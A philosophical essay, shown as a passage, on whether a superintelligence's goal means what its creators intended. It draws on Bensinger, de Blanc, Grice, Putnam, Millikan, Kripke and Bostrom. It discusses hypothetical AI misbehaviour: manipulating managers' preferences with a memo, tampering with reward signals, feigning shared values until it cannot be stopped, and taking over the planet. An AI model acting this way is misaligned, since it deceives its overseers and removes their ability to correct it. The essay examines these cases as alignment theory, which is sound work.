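
The other participant objected that, on this definition, volcanoes and protons have goals too. Bensinger accepted that we could talk about them that way, but said it's useful only for systems whose workings are too complicated to follow directly. A harder objection involved two robots that paint everything blue. Someone installs a button that alters human brains so that everything looks blue. One robot presses the button and stops painting, while the other ignores it and carries on. They had produced the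 same outcomes until then, but it seems wrong to say they had the same goal.

Bensinger added that what matters is how a system would behave across many possible situations, not just what it has done so far. This works for both the robots and the detectors. The shape detector and the paper detector differ even before anyone shows them a miniature clip, because they would respond differently to one.

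This is a good answer to Kruel's claim that a vague instruction would leave a machine with nothing to aim at, but it is much less useful for predicting what the machine would do. A machine that fills a warehouse and stops has a goal in Bensinger's sense, and so does one that dismantles the planet. We have to look at how people built and trained the machine to find out which kind we have.

His answer also doesn't rule out a machine investigating its own goal. A third participant described a machine whose goal is encrypted and takes an enormous amount of computing to decrypt. The machine would decrypt the goal first and then pursue it. Bensinger replied that a sufficiently well-encrypted goal shouldn't count as one of the machine's preferences. But in an easier case, a machine built to make as many as possible of whatever a note in the company safe describes would have a definite aim and a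 very good reason to open the safe.

A machine with the intention-dependent goal from the previous section, to make whatever its managers had in mind, would have the same sort of reason to study its managers. Its goal refers to what they intended, which it doesn't yet know. If its goal refers only to the shape of a piece of wire, it will study wire, and it will study the managers only as far as they help or hinder it.

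### When the old categories stop applying

The machine might not always be able to apply its test for paperclips, though everything so far assumes that it can. De Blanc (2011) explains in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* that an agent evaluates its actions using a model of what the world contains, which he calls its ontology. If the agent's utility function refers to things in that model, and the agent replaces the model with a better one, the function may no longer apply to anything.

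De Blanc gives the example of an agent that knows only classical physics and has the goal of keeping part of a room at a certain temperature, which its programmers define by the movement of atoms. The agent then learns quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, and its new model may not include them at all. It can now predict the future better, but it can't tell which future it is supposed to bring about. A paperclip machine whose function referred to solid wire could have the same problem, and a goal that had been precise would then be open.

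One way to avoid the problem is to define the goal in terms of the agent's own inputs, which stay the same when its model changes. AIXI, a theoretical universal agent designed by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, does this by always maximising a reward signal. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because people care about changes in the world, and the signal is only a proxy for them. The agent might manipulate the signal instead of making those changes. The image detector has the same weakness, since a photograph in front of the camera would satisfy it.

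His own proposal is to translate the goal. Call the old utility function U, and let φ be a map that takes each state in the new model to the state or states it most resembles in the old one. The agent scores a new state s by translating it and applying the old function:

new score of s = U(φ(s))

When φ(s) is spread over several old states, the agent takes the average of their scores, weighted by probability.

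Finding φ is the difficult part. De Blanc looks for a pair of maps, one in each direction, that let each model imitate the other as closely as possible. If a state in the new model is translated into the old one, used there to predict what some action would do, and the prediction is translated back, the result should be close to what the new model predicts directly. The two models' predictions of what the agent will see should also match. A computer program adjusts the maps to make the total mismatch as small as it can.

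He tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions. The agent can move left or right, but can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five positions. After ten runs from random starting points, the program's best map matched the new left end to the old left end and the new right end to the old right end. It matched the new second position to the old second and the new fourth to the old third, and split the middle position almost evenly between the old second and third. The translated goal scored the right end 1 and everywhere else 0, so the agent should still go to the right end, as most people would expect.

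De Blanc's method can also translate a goal into something the programmers didn't mean. Suppose the original goal in the example was instead to stand in the third position, which in the old corridor was both third from the left and next to the right end. The map gives a score of 1 to the fourth position in the new corridor and about 0.5 to the third, so the agent goes next to the right end. If the programmers meant "third from the left", this is the wrong place. The method can't detect the error because it compares only the structure of the two models and uses no information about what the programmers meant.

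De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and doesn't claim that it solves the problem. It works only for a certain class of models and takes too much computation for large ones. People face such crises too, so he also suggests finding out how they reinterpret their values when their picture of the world changes.

For a hand-written goal, the critics' case is strongest in an ontological crisis, because the old function no longer gives an answer. The machine needs some way to continue, and asking what its creators were trying to achieve would be sensible. It could also preserve the structure of the old goal, as de Blanc's agent does, or keep using an old detector that still returns a number for reasons nobody intended. Which of these it does depends on the procedure its builders gave it for revising its goal, or on whatever training left in place of one, and not on its discovery of quantum physics.

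## Can human intentions, as facts about the world, settle what a goal means?

The critics treat what the company wanted as a fact about the physical world. That seems right, since what the managers want has something to do with the state of their brains. But the number of dust specks on the sample paperclip is also a physical fact, and nobody thinks it settles what the machine should make. If the company's intention is a physical fact, the machine can discover it, but that doesn't make it more relevant than the dust to what the machine should make.

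### Prediction, reference and authority

Someone who says that human volition is a physical fact could be making any of three claims:

- **Prediction:** what people intend helps a machine predict what they will do.
- **Reference:** what people intend fixes which things the words of a goal refer to.
- **Authority:** what people intend has the final say over what the machine does.

Hardly anyone disputes that knowing people's intentions would help a superintelligence predict what they do, but this gives critics little support for the view that those intentions settle what its goal means. A chess player who works out that her opponent intends to take her queen can better predict his next move, but his intention doesn't define checkmate or oblige her to let him take the queen.

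An intention can settle what an order refers to without having any authority over the person interpreting it. Suppose a codebreaker intercepts an enemy order to attack "the bridge", and there are two bridges nearby. The enemy commander's intention settles which one the order refers to, so the codebreaker has to work out what he meant. But understanding the order doesn't make her want to carry it out.

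The critics need the claim about reference to establish the intended reading, and a further claim about authority to show that the machine would act on it. Reference matters only if something in the machine makes its behaviour depend on what a word refers to. If the goal is written as code, the programmers could rename "paperclip" to "x17" and the machine would behave exactly as before.

### What the company meant

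The philosopher Paul Grice, in *Meaning* (1957), gives the critics their most direct support. He distinguishes two kinds of meaning. If spots mean measles, the patient has measles. But three rings on a bus bell can mean that the bus is full even when the conductor is mistaken and there are seats left. The meaning of the rings depends on what someone was trying to communicate.

Roughly, a speaker means something by an utterance if she intends it to affect an audience by getting them to recognise that intention. A policeman who waves to stop a car means something by the wave, because he relies on the driver to see what he wants. If he stood in front of the car instead, he would only need the driver to see him there, not to recognise what he wants.

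When the company types "maximise paperclips", it relies on the machine to recognise what it wants, and it doesn't want the Earth's crust turned into wire. Grice adds that we use context to decide between possible meanings, so a man who shouts "pump" at a fire isn't asking for a bicycle pump. The company's warehouse and its order for 5,000 clips provide plenty of context. On Grice's view, then, the instruction meant what the company intended, and a machine that reported the literal reading as the company's meaning would be wrong.

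This is a good argument, but it covers less than the critics might hope. Grice counts only the speaker's primary intention. If I tell a man something to get him to act, what I want him to do isn't part of what my words meant. The company asks for paperclips because it wants a profit, but "profit" isn't what it meant by "paperclips". It is less clear whether "without hurting anyone" is part of what it meant. The managers certainly want that, but they may not have intended to communicate it.

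Grice's later work on implied meaning might fill the gap. A driver says he is low on petrol, and his passenger answers that there is a station around the corner. She implies that it is open without saying so. The company could imply "within the law" in the same way. However, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* (2005), he focused on cases in which people communicate to achieve a shared goal and know that they share it. The dispute here is about whether the company and its machine share a goal. An eavesdropper, or a machine with other aims, could still work out what the passenger implied, but would only be learning a fact about somebody else's conversation.

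Grice also requires the effect to be within the audience's control, so that recognising the intention gives the audience a reason and doesn't merely cause a reaction. Someone who understands a request can therefore refuse it. Grice also distinguishes what a speaker means on an occasion from what a sentence means in general. A machine built to follow the general meaning of English sentences could know what the company meant and still act on the general meaning of its words.

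### What the word refers to

According to Grice, a speaker's intentions determine what the speaker means. In *The meaning of 'meaning'*, Hilary Putnam (1975) argues that what a word refers to depends partly on things outside anybody's head. He imagines Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the liquid in its lakes is a different chemical, XYZ, instead of H₂O. It looks and tastes the same, and people there call it "water". In 1750 nobody on either planet knew any chemistry, so an Earthling and his exact double could have had all the same thoughts about "water". The Earthling's word still referred to H₂O and his double's to XYZ.

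Putnam (1973) admits that he can't tell an elm from a beech. His ideas of the two trees are the same, yet when he says "elm" he refers to elms, because other people in his community can tell them apart. He calls this a "division of linguistic labor". Similarly, a manager can order clips made of galvanised steel without knowing how it differs from stainless steel. The order refers to galvanised steel because metalworkers know the difference, and a machine that studied only the manager's brain would miss what the order refers to.

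This partly helps the critics, since it means a machine could investigate what a goal means and get it right. But it also gives the creators less control over that meaning. The metal and the metalworkers help determine what the order refers to, whatever the manager had in mind when he placed it.

Putnam's account of pointing at a sample is more useful to them. If I point at a glass and say "this is water", I assume that the liquid is the same as most of what people call water. If the glass contains gin, I don't intend anyone to accept my definition, and some "fallback" condition applies. Suppose the company shows its machine an earring shaped like a paperclip, thinking it is a real one. A machine that simply copies samples will make earrings, but one that treats the sample as Putnam describes will notice that the company's assumption was false and look for a better example.

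Chemists can find out whether two liquids are the same because water has a hidden structure. Paperclips come in steel, brass and plastic, so no laboratory test will show whether Petersen's clip 20 nanometres long is "the same thing" as the ordinary ones. Putnam also points out that everyday words have many borderline cases. Some things are clearly trees and some clearly aren't, and even the line between the clear cases and the doubtful ones is fuzzy. The word "paperclip" may not settle whether the tiny clip counts.

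### What the thing is for

Brass and plastic clips presumably share the job of holding paper together. In *In Defense of Proper Functions*, the philosopher Ruth Millikan (1989) argues that a thing's function comes from its history rather than from what it can do now. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because earlier hearts pumped blood, which helped their owners have descendants. New inventions have no such ancestors, but they can derive a function from whatever produced them, including a person's purpose. Koslicki (2023), in *Artifacts and the Limits of Agentive Authority*, describes a more direct view, on which an artifact is whatever its original author intended it to be.

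Millikan's theory explains failure well. A can opener that won't open a can is still a can opener, because opening cans is what it is for. By the same reasoning, a machine that people built to supply a company with paperclips still has that function even while it dismantles the planet, so it is a defective paperclip supplier. Millikan's theory is a respectable one, and it implies that Loosemore's programmers are right when they tell their machine that its plan results from a design error.

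But it doesn't give them authority over the machine. Millikan (2021), in *Biofunctions*, explains that she never intended "proper" to be prescriptive or evaluative. A function sets a standard that a thing can fail to meet, but an average is also a standard of a sort. The broken can opener fails to meet its standard without disobeying anybody. Even if the programmers are completely right about what their machine is for, whether knowing this could move the machine to act is a further question.

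Millikan's theory also undermines Petersen's hope that clips nobody could use might not count as paperclips. On her account, a thing can keep its function when it is malformed, or when the conditions it needs have disappeared. A can opener would still be a can opener in a world without cans. Clips on a planet with no paper left would then still be paperclips, at least if the machine had copied them from ordinary ones. Even the half-millimetre clip that passes the shape detector might count as a malformed paperclip. The company doesn't want a trillion malformed paperclips, but the machine couldn't learn that from a paperclip's function.

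The machine also has more than one function. Millikan notes that biological traits usually have a series of functions, each helping to bring about the next, and machines seem similar. The motors bend wire, which makes clips, which fill orders, which bring in money. Each step is one of the machine's functions, and a superintelligence could take any of them to extremes.

The theories of Grice, Putnam and Millikan can disagree about whether a goal means what its creator intended. In *Proper Function and Convention in Speech Acts*, Millikan (2021) objects to the whole of Grice's theory of communication, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning and Communication* presents the appeal to function as an alternative to the appeal to speakers' intentions. Suppose a manager types "paperclips" when he means staples. Grice would ask what he intended to get across, which was staples. But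 the word he typed still refers to paperclips in his community, and its history gives it the job of picking out paperclips. A sensible assistant would check with him, but a designer still has to decide what the machine should do if he can't be reached, and the theories of meaning don't settle that.

### Does an intention contain all the answers?

A more radical doubt comes from Saul Kripke's reading of Ludwig Wittgenstein. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* describes someone who has never dealt with numbers larger than 57 and works out that 68 + 57 is 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" this person has always meant a different operation, "quus", which gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. Every sum the person has done fits both operations, so the sceptic asks what makes 125 the right answer, given what the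 person meant.

We can do the same to the company's instruction by defining a "quaperclip" as an ordinary paperclip while fewer than a trillion of them exist, and after that as any bent scrap of wire. Everything the managers have ever called a paperclip is also a quaperclip. Appealing to their intentions instead of their words doesn't avoid the problem, because the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* notes that it can be put in terms of intentions and concepts too. If the managers' past uses of the word fit many rules, their past thoughts about paperclips do as well.

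The managers' likely reactions to particular objects don't by themselves settle whether they meant paperclips, because some of those reactions could be mistaken. They probably would have rejected the scraps if anyone had shown them some, but they might also have mistakenly accepted the earring. To use their likely reactions as a guide, the machine needs to know which are mistakes, and it can't know that without already knowing what the managers meant.

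Kripke's sceptical puzzle gives no good reason to worry that a superintelligence would make quaperclips instead of paperclips. People use "plus" without trouble, and any competent investigator would prefer the simpler rule. The puzzle is also just as much a problem for the literal reading of the goal as for the intended one. But it does undermine the idea that an intention is a complete list of answers, stored in a manager's brain, that a sufficiently clever machine could read off.

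Even without Kripke's argument, some questions about what the managers intended have no answer. They never thought about clips 20 nanometres long, for example. Grice noticed that when we ask a speaker afterwards what he meant, the answer is sometimes "more like a decision" than a memory, as when a philosopher has to explain an unclear passage in his own work. If the machine asks the managers about tiny clips, they will probably make up a policy on the spot, and their answer could depend on how the machine words the question. If the machine works out the answer without asking, it is predicting a decision that the managers haven't made yet.

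Sometimes the creators lack the concepts they would need to decide what a goal means. Conitzer imagines humans who are aligned with ants, meaning they do what the ants would want "by the ants' own concepts". In one version, the humans never develop a theory of infectious disease and don't know what to do when a bad one strikes, though we know they could have found ways to stop it from spreading. He concludes that this vision of alignment falls short. A superintelligence might likewise find out exactly what we think about a situation and learn that we have no thoughts about the part that matters.

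### Whose intention, and which one?

The discussion so far has assumed that "the managers" agree with each other. In practice, designers consult users, makers advise designers, and everyone has slightly different ideas about the product. *Doing Things with Things* points out that anyone who bases a thing's function on its maker's intention therefore needs an account of collective intentions. Grice met a similar difficulty with traffic lights. A red light means that the traffic must stop, but he found it very unnatural to say that somebody, such as the local Corporation, meant this by it.

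Taking a vote doesn't always produce an intention that makes sense. Suppose three managers consider the miniature clip:

| Manager | Is a paperclip anything with the sample's shape, and nothing else? | Does the miniature have that shape? | Is the miniature a paperclip? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Production | Yes | No, because size is part of shape | No |
| Design | No, because it must hold paper | Yes | No |
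| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each manager is consistent, but the majority's views contradict each other: everything with the sample's shape is a paperclip, the miniature has that shape, and the miniature isn't a paperclip. A superintelligence could discover all nine opinions without finding out what "the company" intended. It would need a rule for combining them, and several are reasonable. Accepting the majority's definition and working out whether the miniature fits it would make the miniature a paperclip, while going straight to the vote on the miniature would not.

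The facts about a single manager's intentions can also conflict. She meant the machine to make lots of paperclips, and she wanted a profitable year. If she had known that her biggest customer was about to stop using paper, she would have wanted the machine to make something else. A helpful employee would tell her about the customer, but suppose the machine can't reach her and has to choose. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) makes the general point that if preferences operate at several layers, it is unclear which should be authoritative. Every layer is a fact about the same manager, so "do what she intended" doesn't determine which one the machine should follow.

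*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment (2024)* considers informed preferences as a partial solution. The AI's target is an underlying preference that the person doesn't fully know yet. This works for the manager who hasn't heard about her customer. It helps much less if her informed preferences themselves change because she has drifted, made a choice, or become a different sort of person. The AI then has more than one set of informed preferences to satisfy, each held at a different time.

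### Changing people instead of the world

A machine that consults people's wishes can also change them. The LessWrong robot gave up painting things blue and pressed the button that made everything look blue to humans. If its goal was for as many things as possible to look blue to people, it had not misunderstood that goal.

A goal that refers to human intentions leaves room for the same shortcut. Suppose the managers want 5,000 paperclips, and the machine's score is the share of the wanted clips that it has delivered, up to a maximum of 1:

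score = clips delivered ÷ clips wanted

The machine has delivered 3,000 paperclips, so its score is 0.6, and it has run out of wire. It could buy more wire and make the other 2,000, or it could write a memo convincing the managers that they only needed 3,000. Either plan would raise its score to 1. The machine will write the memo if that takes fewer resources and nothing else in the goal penalises it.

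This is a serious problem for the critics because it affects a machine that reads its goal correctly, knows what the managers want, and cares about giving it to them. *Constructive Alignment* makes the same point about real systems. If alignment means only satisfying people's expressed preferences, it can't distinguish a system that respects them from one that gets compliance by shaping what they want.

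One remedy is to define the goal by what the creators intended when they gave the instruction. The machine then divides by 5,000 no matter what happens later. The memo leaves its score at 0.6, so it has to buy the wire. Similarly, if the painting robot had to make things look blue to people as they were on Monday, pressing the button on Tuesday wouldn't help it.

But people change their minds for good reasons. Suppose a customer cancels an order on Wednesday and the managers now want only 3,000 clips. The machine with the fixed goal still gains by making another 2,000 that nobody will buy. The managers can protest, but the machine will treat their protests only as evidence of what they wanted on Monday. Fixing the date also doesn't protect them from earlier influence, because a machine that must follow whatever they type on Friday has a reason to start influencing them on Thursday.

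The alternative is to track the intention over time, which handles the cancelled order but again lets the machine gain by manipulating the managers with the memo. Averaging the machine's score over the week doesn't solve this, because the machine could gain even more by changing the managers' minds early. The cancellation and the memo both reduce the number of clips the managers want from 5,000 to 3,000. The fixed score keeps the target at 5,000 in both cases and the tracking score lowers it to 3,000 in both, so neither distinguishes a lost customer from a manipulated manager.

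*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily and later tells it to disregard this and help her order fast food. It is unclear whether the assistant should respect her original preference or her current one. In a worse case, the assistant has influenced her towards guilt-free unhealthy eating, and she now endorses what it did, though she would have been horrified at the start. The paper notes that existing alignment techniques usually model a person's preferences as a single reward function that never changes, which leaves it unclear which of her preferences they serve.

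Telling the machine to track only the changes it didn't cause in what the managers want would be too strict. If it honestly reports the cancelled order, it changes how many clips they want, and they would be annoyed if it kept quiet. The rule should depend on how the machine changes their minds. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) separates legitimate changes of preference, which an AI should ideally take into account, from illegitimate ones, which we might want it to ignore. The paper discusses people deciding who should receive a kidney. Someone's later answers seem the better guide if they changed because she formed clearer views, but her earlier answers might be better if the change came from no longer weighing all the information. To tell these cases apart, the machine would have to understand why her answers changed.

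A superintelligence could trace exactly how the memo and the cancelled order each changed the managers' minds. It would still need a rule about which of those changes to respect. If the rule were to respect whichever changes the managers would approve of, it would need to know whether to ask them before or after they read the memo.

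## Does knowing what the creators meant give a system a reason to do it?

Suppose the machine overcomes all these difficulties and knows exactly what the managers meant by "maximise paperclips" and which of their later changes of mind ought to count. The critics' argument still requires it to act on this knowledge. Rob Bensinger put his reply to them in the title of his September 2013 LessWrong essay, *The genie knows, but doesn't care*.

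### The genie that knows

Bensinger uses a story to show that a superintelligence could understand a wish perfectly well and have no interest in granting it. A man summons a superintelligence, wishes for it to fulfil his values, and ends up in a heap of ashes. He then tries to prove that this can't have happened. He argues that a superintelligence couldn't be too stupid to understand the wish or too weak to grant it, and that it would hate him only if somebody had made it hateful, which nobody did. He concludes that the disaster is impossible and the world is safe, because he hasn't considered that the machine might be indifferent to his wish.

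If Bensinger's machine paid any attention to spoken commands, it would carry them out in whatever way best suited its own values. Such a machine is easy to forget because genies that spoil wishes in fiction are usually malicious tricksters or bunglers, and it is neither.

Bensinger separates the machine's map of the world from its utility function. A superintelligence has a very good map, which will include its creators' values, perhaps in more detail than they could supply themselves. But the utility function determines what the machine tries to achieve, and improving the map doesn't change that goal.

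Suppose the machine is choosing between filling the company's order for 5,000 clips and taking over the planet to make a trillion. At first it thinks there is a 60% chance that the managers meant the trillion. Then it reads their emails and becomes certain that they meant the 5,000. Its goal could score a plan by the number of clips, or it could be intention-dependent, giving a plan 1 if the managers meant it and 0 if they didn't.

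| Plan | Clip count, before the emails | Clip count, after | Intention score, before the emails | Intention score, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fill the order | 5,000 | 5,000 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Take over the planet | 1 trillion | 1 trillion | 0.6 | 0 |

The machine learns the same fact about the managers from the emails whichever goal it has. It then drops the takeover immediately if it has the intention-dependent goal, but still prefers the trillion if it has the clip-counting goal.

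Bensinger was answering Loosemore's remark about the machine that would fry its own circuits, though Loosemore protested that he had made a different charge, that the machine was incoherent. The table is enough to answer the simpler claim that a machine clever enough to be dangerous would know what we meant and therefore do it. It describes, without contradiction, a machine that knows what we meant and doesn't do it.

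### The Outcome Pump

Bensinger wrote his essay as a follow-up to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, in which Yudkowsky imagines a device called the Outcome Pump. The user specifies an outcome, and the pump uses a tiny time machine to keep resetting time until that outcome happens.

The pump can also make an outcome more likely without guaranteeing it. Suppose the user tosses a fair coin, and the pump resets time in 99% of the cases where it lands heads and 1% of the cases where it lands tails. The chances of getting each result without a reset are then

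heads: 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005

tails: 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.495

so the odds are 99 to 1 in favour of tails. To get as much as possible of something, such as money from a mysterious cash machine, the user makes a reset less likely the more money comes out. Yudkowsky calls the rule that sets these probabilities the future function. It does the same job as a utility function.

Now the user's elderly mother is trapped in a burning building, and he can't reach her because he is in a wheelchair. The pump doesn't understand English, but it has scanners and can match patterns. He holds up her photograph and sets the future function so that a reset becomes less likely the further she gets from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and hurls her body high into the air. The pump has an Emergency Regret Button, but the future function makes it extremely unlikely that he will press it, and a burning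 beam falls on him as he reaches for it.

The man making the wish could forbid explosions, but then his mother might fall from a second-storey window and break her neck. He could keep adding prohibitions, but he would never finish, because he cares about much more than her distance from the building. He wants her alive, unhurt and not traumatised. He would sacrifice the family dog to save her, though he would rather not, and he wouldn't trade another person's life for hers. He may be unsure about trading a convicted murderer's life. Yudkowsky concludes that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality." A safe genie would have to share all the standards we use to judge outcomes, and then we wouldn't need to make a wish.

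That conclusion is too strong for a device with few options. A fire engine that can only raise a ladder doesn't need to be programmed with the value of a dog's life. Yudkowsky makes an exception for genies that aren't very powerful or intelligent. The more ways a machine has to reach its goal, the more of our values it needs to rule out the bad ways.

Yudkowsky's argument doesn't depend on the pump's ignorance of what a mother is, though readers could easily think it does. In a note added in May 2024 to reject that reading, he says he never argued that a superintelligence would find human values hard to understand or predict. His point was about how much information those values contain, and therefore how much the builders have to put into the machine's goals. A pump with a perfect mind-reader attached would have a full record of the son's horror at the explosion, but it would still blow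 up the building unless somebody rewrote the future function to use that record.

### Perverse instantiation

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) calls this kind of failure perverse instantiation. The machine achieves the goal its programmers specified, but in a way they didn't foresee and wouldn't want. If the goal is to make people smile, freezing their facial muscles into a grin is more efficient than telling them jokes. If the programmers rule out direct interference with people's faces, the machine could stimulate the part of the brain that controls those muscles.

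If the goal is to make people happy, the machine could put electrodes in the pleasure centres of their brains. Bostrom thinks a superintelligence would find a more efficient method, such as copying people's minds onto computers, recording one minute of ecstasy and replaying it forever.

In an article for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies about Bostrom's argument, John Danaher explains why programmers might miss such plans. People have innate and learned filters that keep these possibilities from occurring to them. When programmers write "make us happy", they rely on a shared understanding of what that involves but leave it out of the goal.

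Bostrom argues that a superintelligence whose final goal is to make people happy will care about what its programmers meant "only instrumentally". He considers the objection that it would surely realise that nobody who asks to be happy wants to become a repeating recording. He replies that it may well realise this, but its goal is to make people happy, not to do what the programmers meant. It might even study their intentions so that it can pretend to share them until it is too powerful for anyone to stop.

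Knowing what its creators meant can give a machine a reason to do it, but perhaps only for a while. A paperclip maximiser has a strong reason to stop at the 5,000 clips ordered, rather than mine the Earth's crust to make more, as long as its managers can switch it off, but it loses that reason once they can't.

The first comment under Bensinger's essay describes how this could fool the people who built the machine. They give it a reward button, which they press whenever it behaves morally. This works well until the machine can outwit them. It then has a reason to tell them that the button has made it truly moral, as their theory predicted. Later, it turns all available matter into reward-button circuitry.

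Anyone who accepts this story will find little comfort in a machine's good behaviour, since a machine that cares about people and one that is waiting for its chance could behave identically. Danaher complains that Bostrom's assumptions here have significant "epistemic costs". He has a point, because if good behaviour never counts in a machine's favour, testing can't reassure anyone. But the critics have the same problem, because they can't use a machine's obedience in the factory as proof that it would obey when nobody could stop it.

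### Hunger and God's law

Sotala compared a machine's goal to hunger, while Kruel's critic compared the machine to a believer trying to live by God's law. Each comparison assumes something about how people built the machine.

Sotala's draft, *Concepts are Difficult, and Unfriendliness is the Default*, responded to the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. Goertzel had complained that people who worry about AI keep talking about minds picked at random, which nobody plans to build. He preferred to give a machine a friendly-looking goal system and raise it with care. Sotala wanted to show that even this machine would probably be dangerous. One of his premises is that the machine's eventual understanding of what we wanted matters only if it guides the machine's actions in the right way.

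Sotala's comparison with hunger supports this premise, since people get hungry whatever they believe about evolution. He admits that people can think about why they get hungry, and that if they could rewrite themselves, they might change when they feel hungry. But they would do it to suit their own goals, such as living longer, rather than evolution's "purposes".

The comparison assumes that a machine's goal works like hunger, which doesn't depend on any belief about what it is for. That is true of a formula typed in by hand, and of the shape detector. But the company's managers have wishes that a system could respect, whereas evolution had none when it produced hunger.

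Sotala has a better example for that case. He imagines discovering that he is a robot disguised as a human, made by a scientist to further the scientist's own goals. He says that even knowing what his creator intended, he wouldn't want to change his values to match, because the new values would conflict with the ones he has. The example is a good reply to anyone who thinks that learning a creator's purpose is enough reason to adopt it.

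Kruel's critic replied that an AGI wouldn't share this human resistance to having its goals revised, and would be more like the believer. But the believer already wants to obey. He keeps the dietary laws because he is devoted to God, and study only tells him what that devotion requires. A historian of religion may understand the laws better than most people who keep them and still eat pork. Kruel is right that a machine with the same devotion to its creators would look for the intended reading. To show that every superintelligence would do so, he has to explain where the devotion comes from. A desire for correct beliefs doesn't supply it, because the historian can have correct beliefs about the laws without being devoted to God.

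Kruel also argued to Sotala that a machine either merely executes fixed behaviour or can reflect on and improve itself, and that a machine of the second kind must interpret its own workings and remove any vagueness. But a machine can examine its own workings without working out what they were meant to achieve. An engineer who inherits a thermostat with no manual can find out exactly when it switches the boiler on without knowing whether the last owner liked a warm house.

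Sotala's comparison fits a machine whose goal doesn't depend on its creators' wishes, while Kruel's fits one whose goal does. We can't tell from either comparison which kind people will build. Another participant in the discussion thought Kruel was implying that programmers would make the AGI seek human help in interpreting its goals. The participant thought programmers were likely to try this and that Sotala's draft hadn't dealt with it adequately.

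### Whose mistake is it?

Kruel's critic and Sotala both describe a machine as interpreting its goal or failing to, which suggests that the machine might get its own goal wrong. Vladimir Nesov, another contributor to LessWrong, thinks this describes the problem poorly. He was replying to someone who had mocked paperclip maximisers as intelligent enough to defeat humanity but stupid enough to misinterpret their goal.

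According to Nesov, a goal that a machine "misinterprets" isn't really the machine's goal, even if its designers intended it to be. The machine's goal is whatever motivates it, and it has no reason to care about the designers' version, however well it understands it. Nesov offers himself as an example, since he understands the goal of maximising paperclips but doesn't pursue it. In the disaster story, then, the designers have failed rather than the machine, because they gave it a different motive from the one they intended.

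The other commenter had a good reply, asking why the machine would be making paperclips if it hadn't misunderstood anybody and had got its goal at random. The company asked for paperclips and the machine makes them, so part of the request must have got through while the rest was lost.

Nesov answers that an agent doesn't pick its own goals, because without goals it isn't yet fully an agent. Its goals come from whatever process created it. In the company's case, that process includes what the programmers typed and any training they did afterwards, and either could have kept "paperclips" but lost "that somebody can use". We could call this a misunderstanding, but it would have happened while people were making the machine. The finished machine can understand the managers perfectly and still have the goal that resulted.

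### Why not program it to do what we mean?

Bensinger argues that even if a superintelligence will know what we mean, we can't use that knowledge to program it to do what we mean. People have to write the seed AI, the first version of the machine, before anything superintelligent exists to help them.

Programmers might try to get round this by instructing the machine to drop its present values and become friendly to humans once it is smart enough to understand what that means. But they have to write that instruction in code too, at a stage when the machine doesn't yet understand the word "friendly". They have to provide signs by which it will recognise friendliness, and it will change itself to fit those signs even if they are slightly wrong. It may later be able to tell that its programmers would have written something else if they had known better, but it will still act on the code they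 did write.

Bensinger compares three approaches. Programmers could write human preferences into the machine themselves. They could program it to find out what people prefer and satisfy those preferences. Or they could program it to follow the real meaning of instructions and then tell it to satisfy people's preferences. The critics like the approach based on meaning because it seems to leave the hard work to the machine. Bensinger gives several reasons to think it might be at least as hard as the others:

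- The seed may be too simple to understand even the instruction to start understanding us.
- "Meaning" may be thousands of separate problems. If brains store different kinds of thought in very different ways, no single method will translate them all.
- Programmers may need to know how human values work before they can write code that works out what people mean, so they would have saved themselves nothing.
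- Language could be messier than ethics. It evolved more recently, and it may vary more between people and be more bound up with culture.
- Even if meaning is the easier problem, it could still be extremely hard, since nobody can capture ordinary concepts in neat definitions, and they may not be consistent or stay the same over time.
- A machine that understands an instruction may still have a lot of freedom in how it carries it out. If it doesn't care about the speaker's unstated aims, it could use that freedom badly.

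Bensinger doesn't claim that it's impossible to make a machine care about its programmers' true intentions. He says that if programmers found the code that did this, they would have solved the safety problem. He objects that the critics treat this code as a clever way of avoiding the problem.

He also gives reasons why powerful AI might arrive first. Far more people were working on making machines intelligent than on making them safe. Intelligence helps with almost any goal, whereas friendliness helps with hardly any. Programmers can also improve a machine's intelligence gradually by testing it against the world, but a test that rewards better and better answers to moral dilemmas is much harder to set up.

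These are predictions about people and projects, and companies' interests count against them. Friendliness may be no use to a paperclip maximiser, but the office-supply company has good reason to want a machine that understands its orders and carries them out as intended. The company will notice if the machine delivers 5,000 unusable clips. Its commercial interest is less helpful if the machine behaves perfectly until nobody can switch it off.

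### Could builders make a machine that cares?

Bensinger's distinction between the map and the utility function refutes the critics' claim that understanding is enough, but it doesn't show that builders will fail to make a machine that cares what they meant. Nesov describes the paperclip maximiser as a counterexample to the idea that only a stupid machine could pursue a silly goal, and he doesn't expect people to build that exact machine. He worries that designers may find it harder than they expect to give a machine the motives they intended, and go ahead anyway.

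A later commenter objected that "doesn't care" in Bensinger's title should be "might not care", and that the essay assumes a hand-coded utility function. He suspected its defenders of arguing only that disaster is possible while suggesting that it is highly likely. The complaint about the title is fair. The essay does give separate reasons for expecting trouble, but several of them depend on people fixing the machine's goal before it learns to understand them.

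The order could be different. Another commenter described a machine with two goals, to understand English and to obey the instruction "be friendly". It would learn what friendliness involves as it learned the language, and its builders could test its understanding along the way. They would still have to make it obedient, which is a large part of the problem, but they wouldn't have to define friendliness in code.

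The question is no longer only hypothetical now that language models exist, and people dispute how much of the old argument still holds given the models' grasp of human values. A comment under Bensinger's essay points to constitutional AI, a training method in which a model judges its own answers against written principles and developers use those judgments to change its behaviour. *Constitutional AI Alignment*, a LessWrong post from May 2026, presents a written constitution as a modern solution to the problem in Yudkowsky's essay on wishes. If a model understands the principles before developers finish shaping its goals, Bensinger's worry about a seed too simple to understand us is much weaker. His worry about what a machine does with an instruction it understands still applies, because training must also make the principles govern the model's behaviour.

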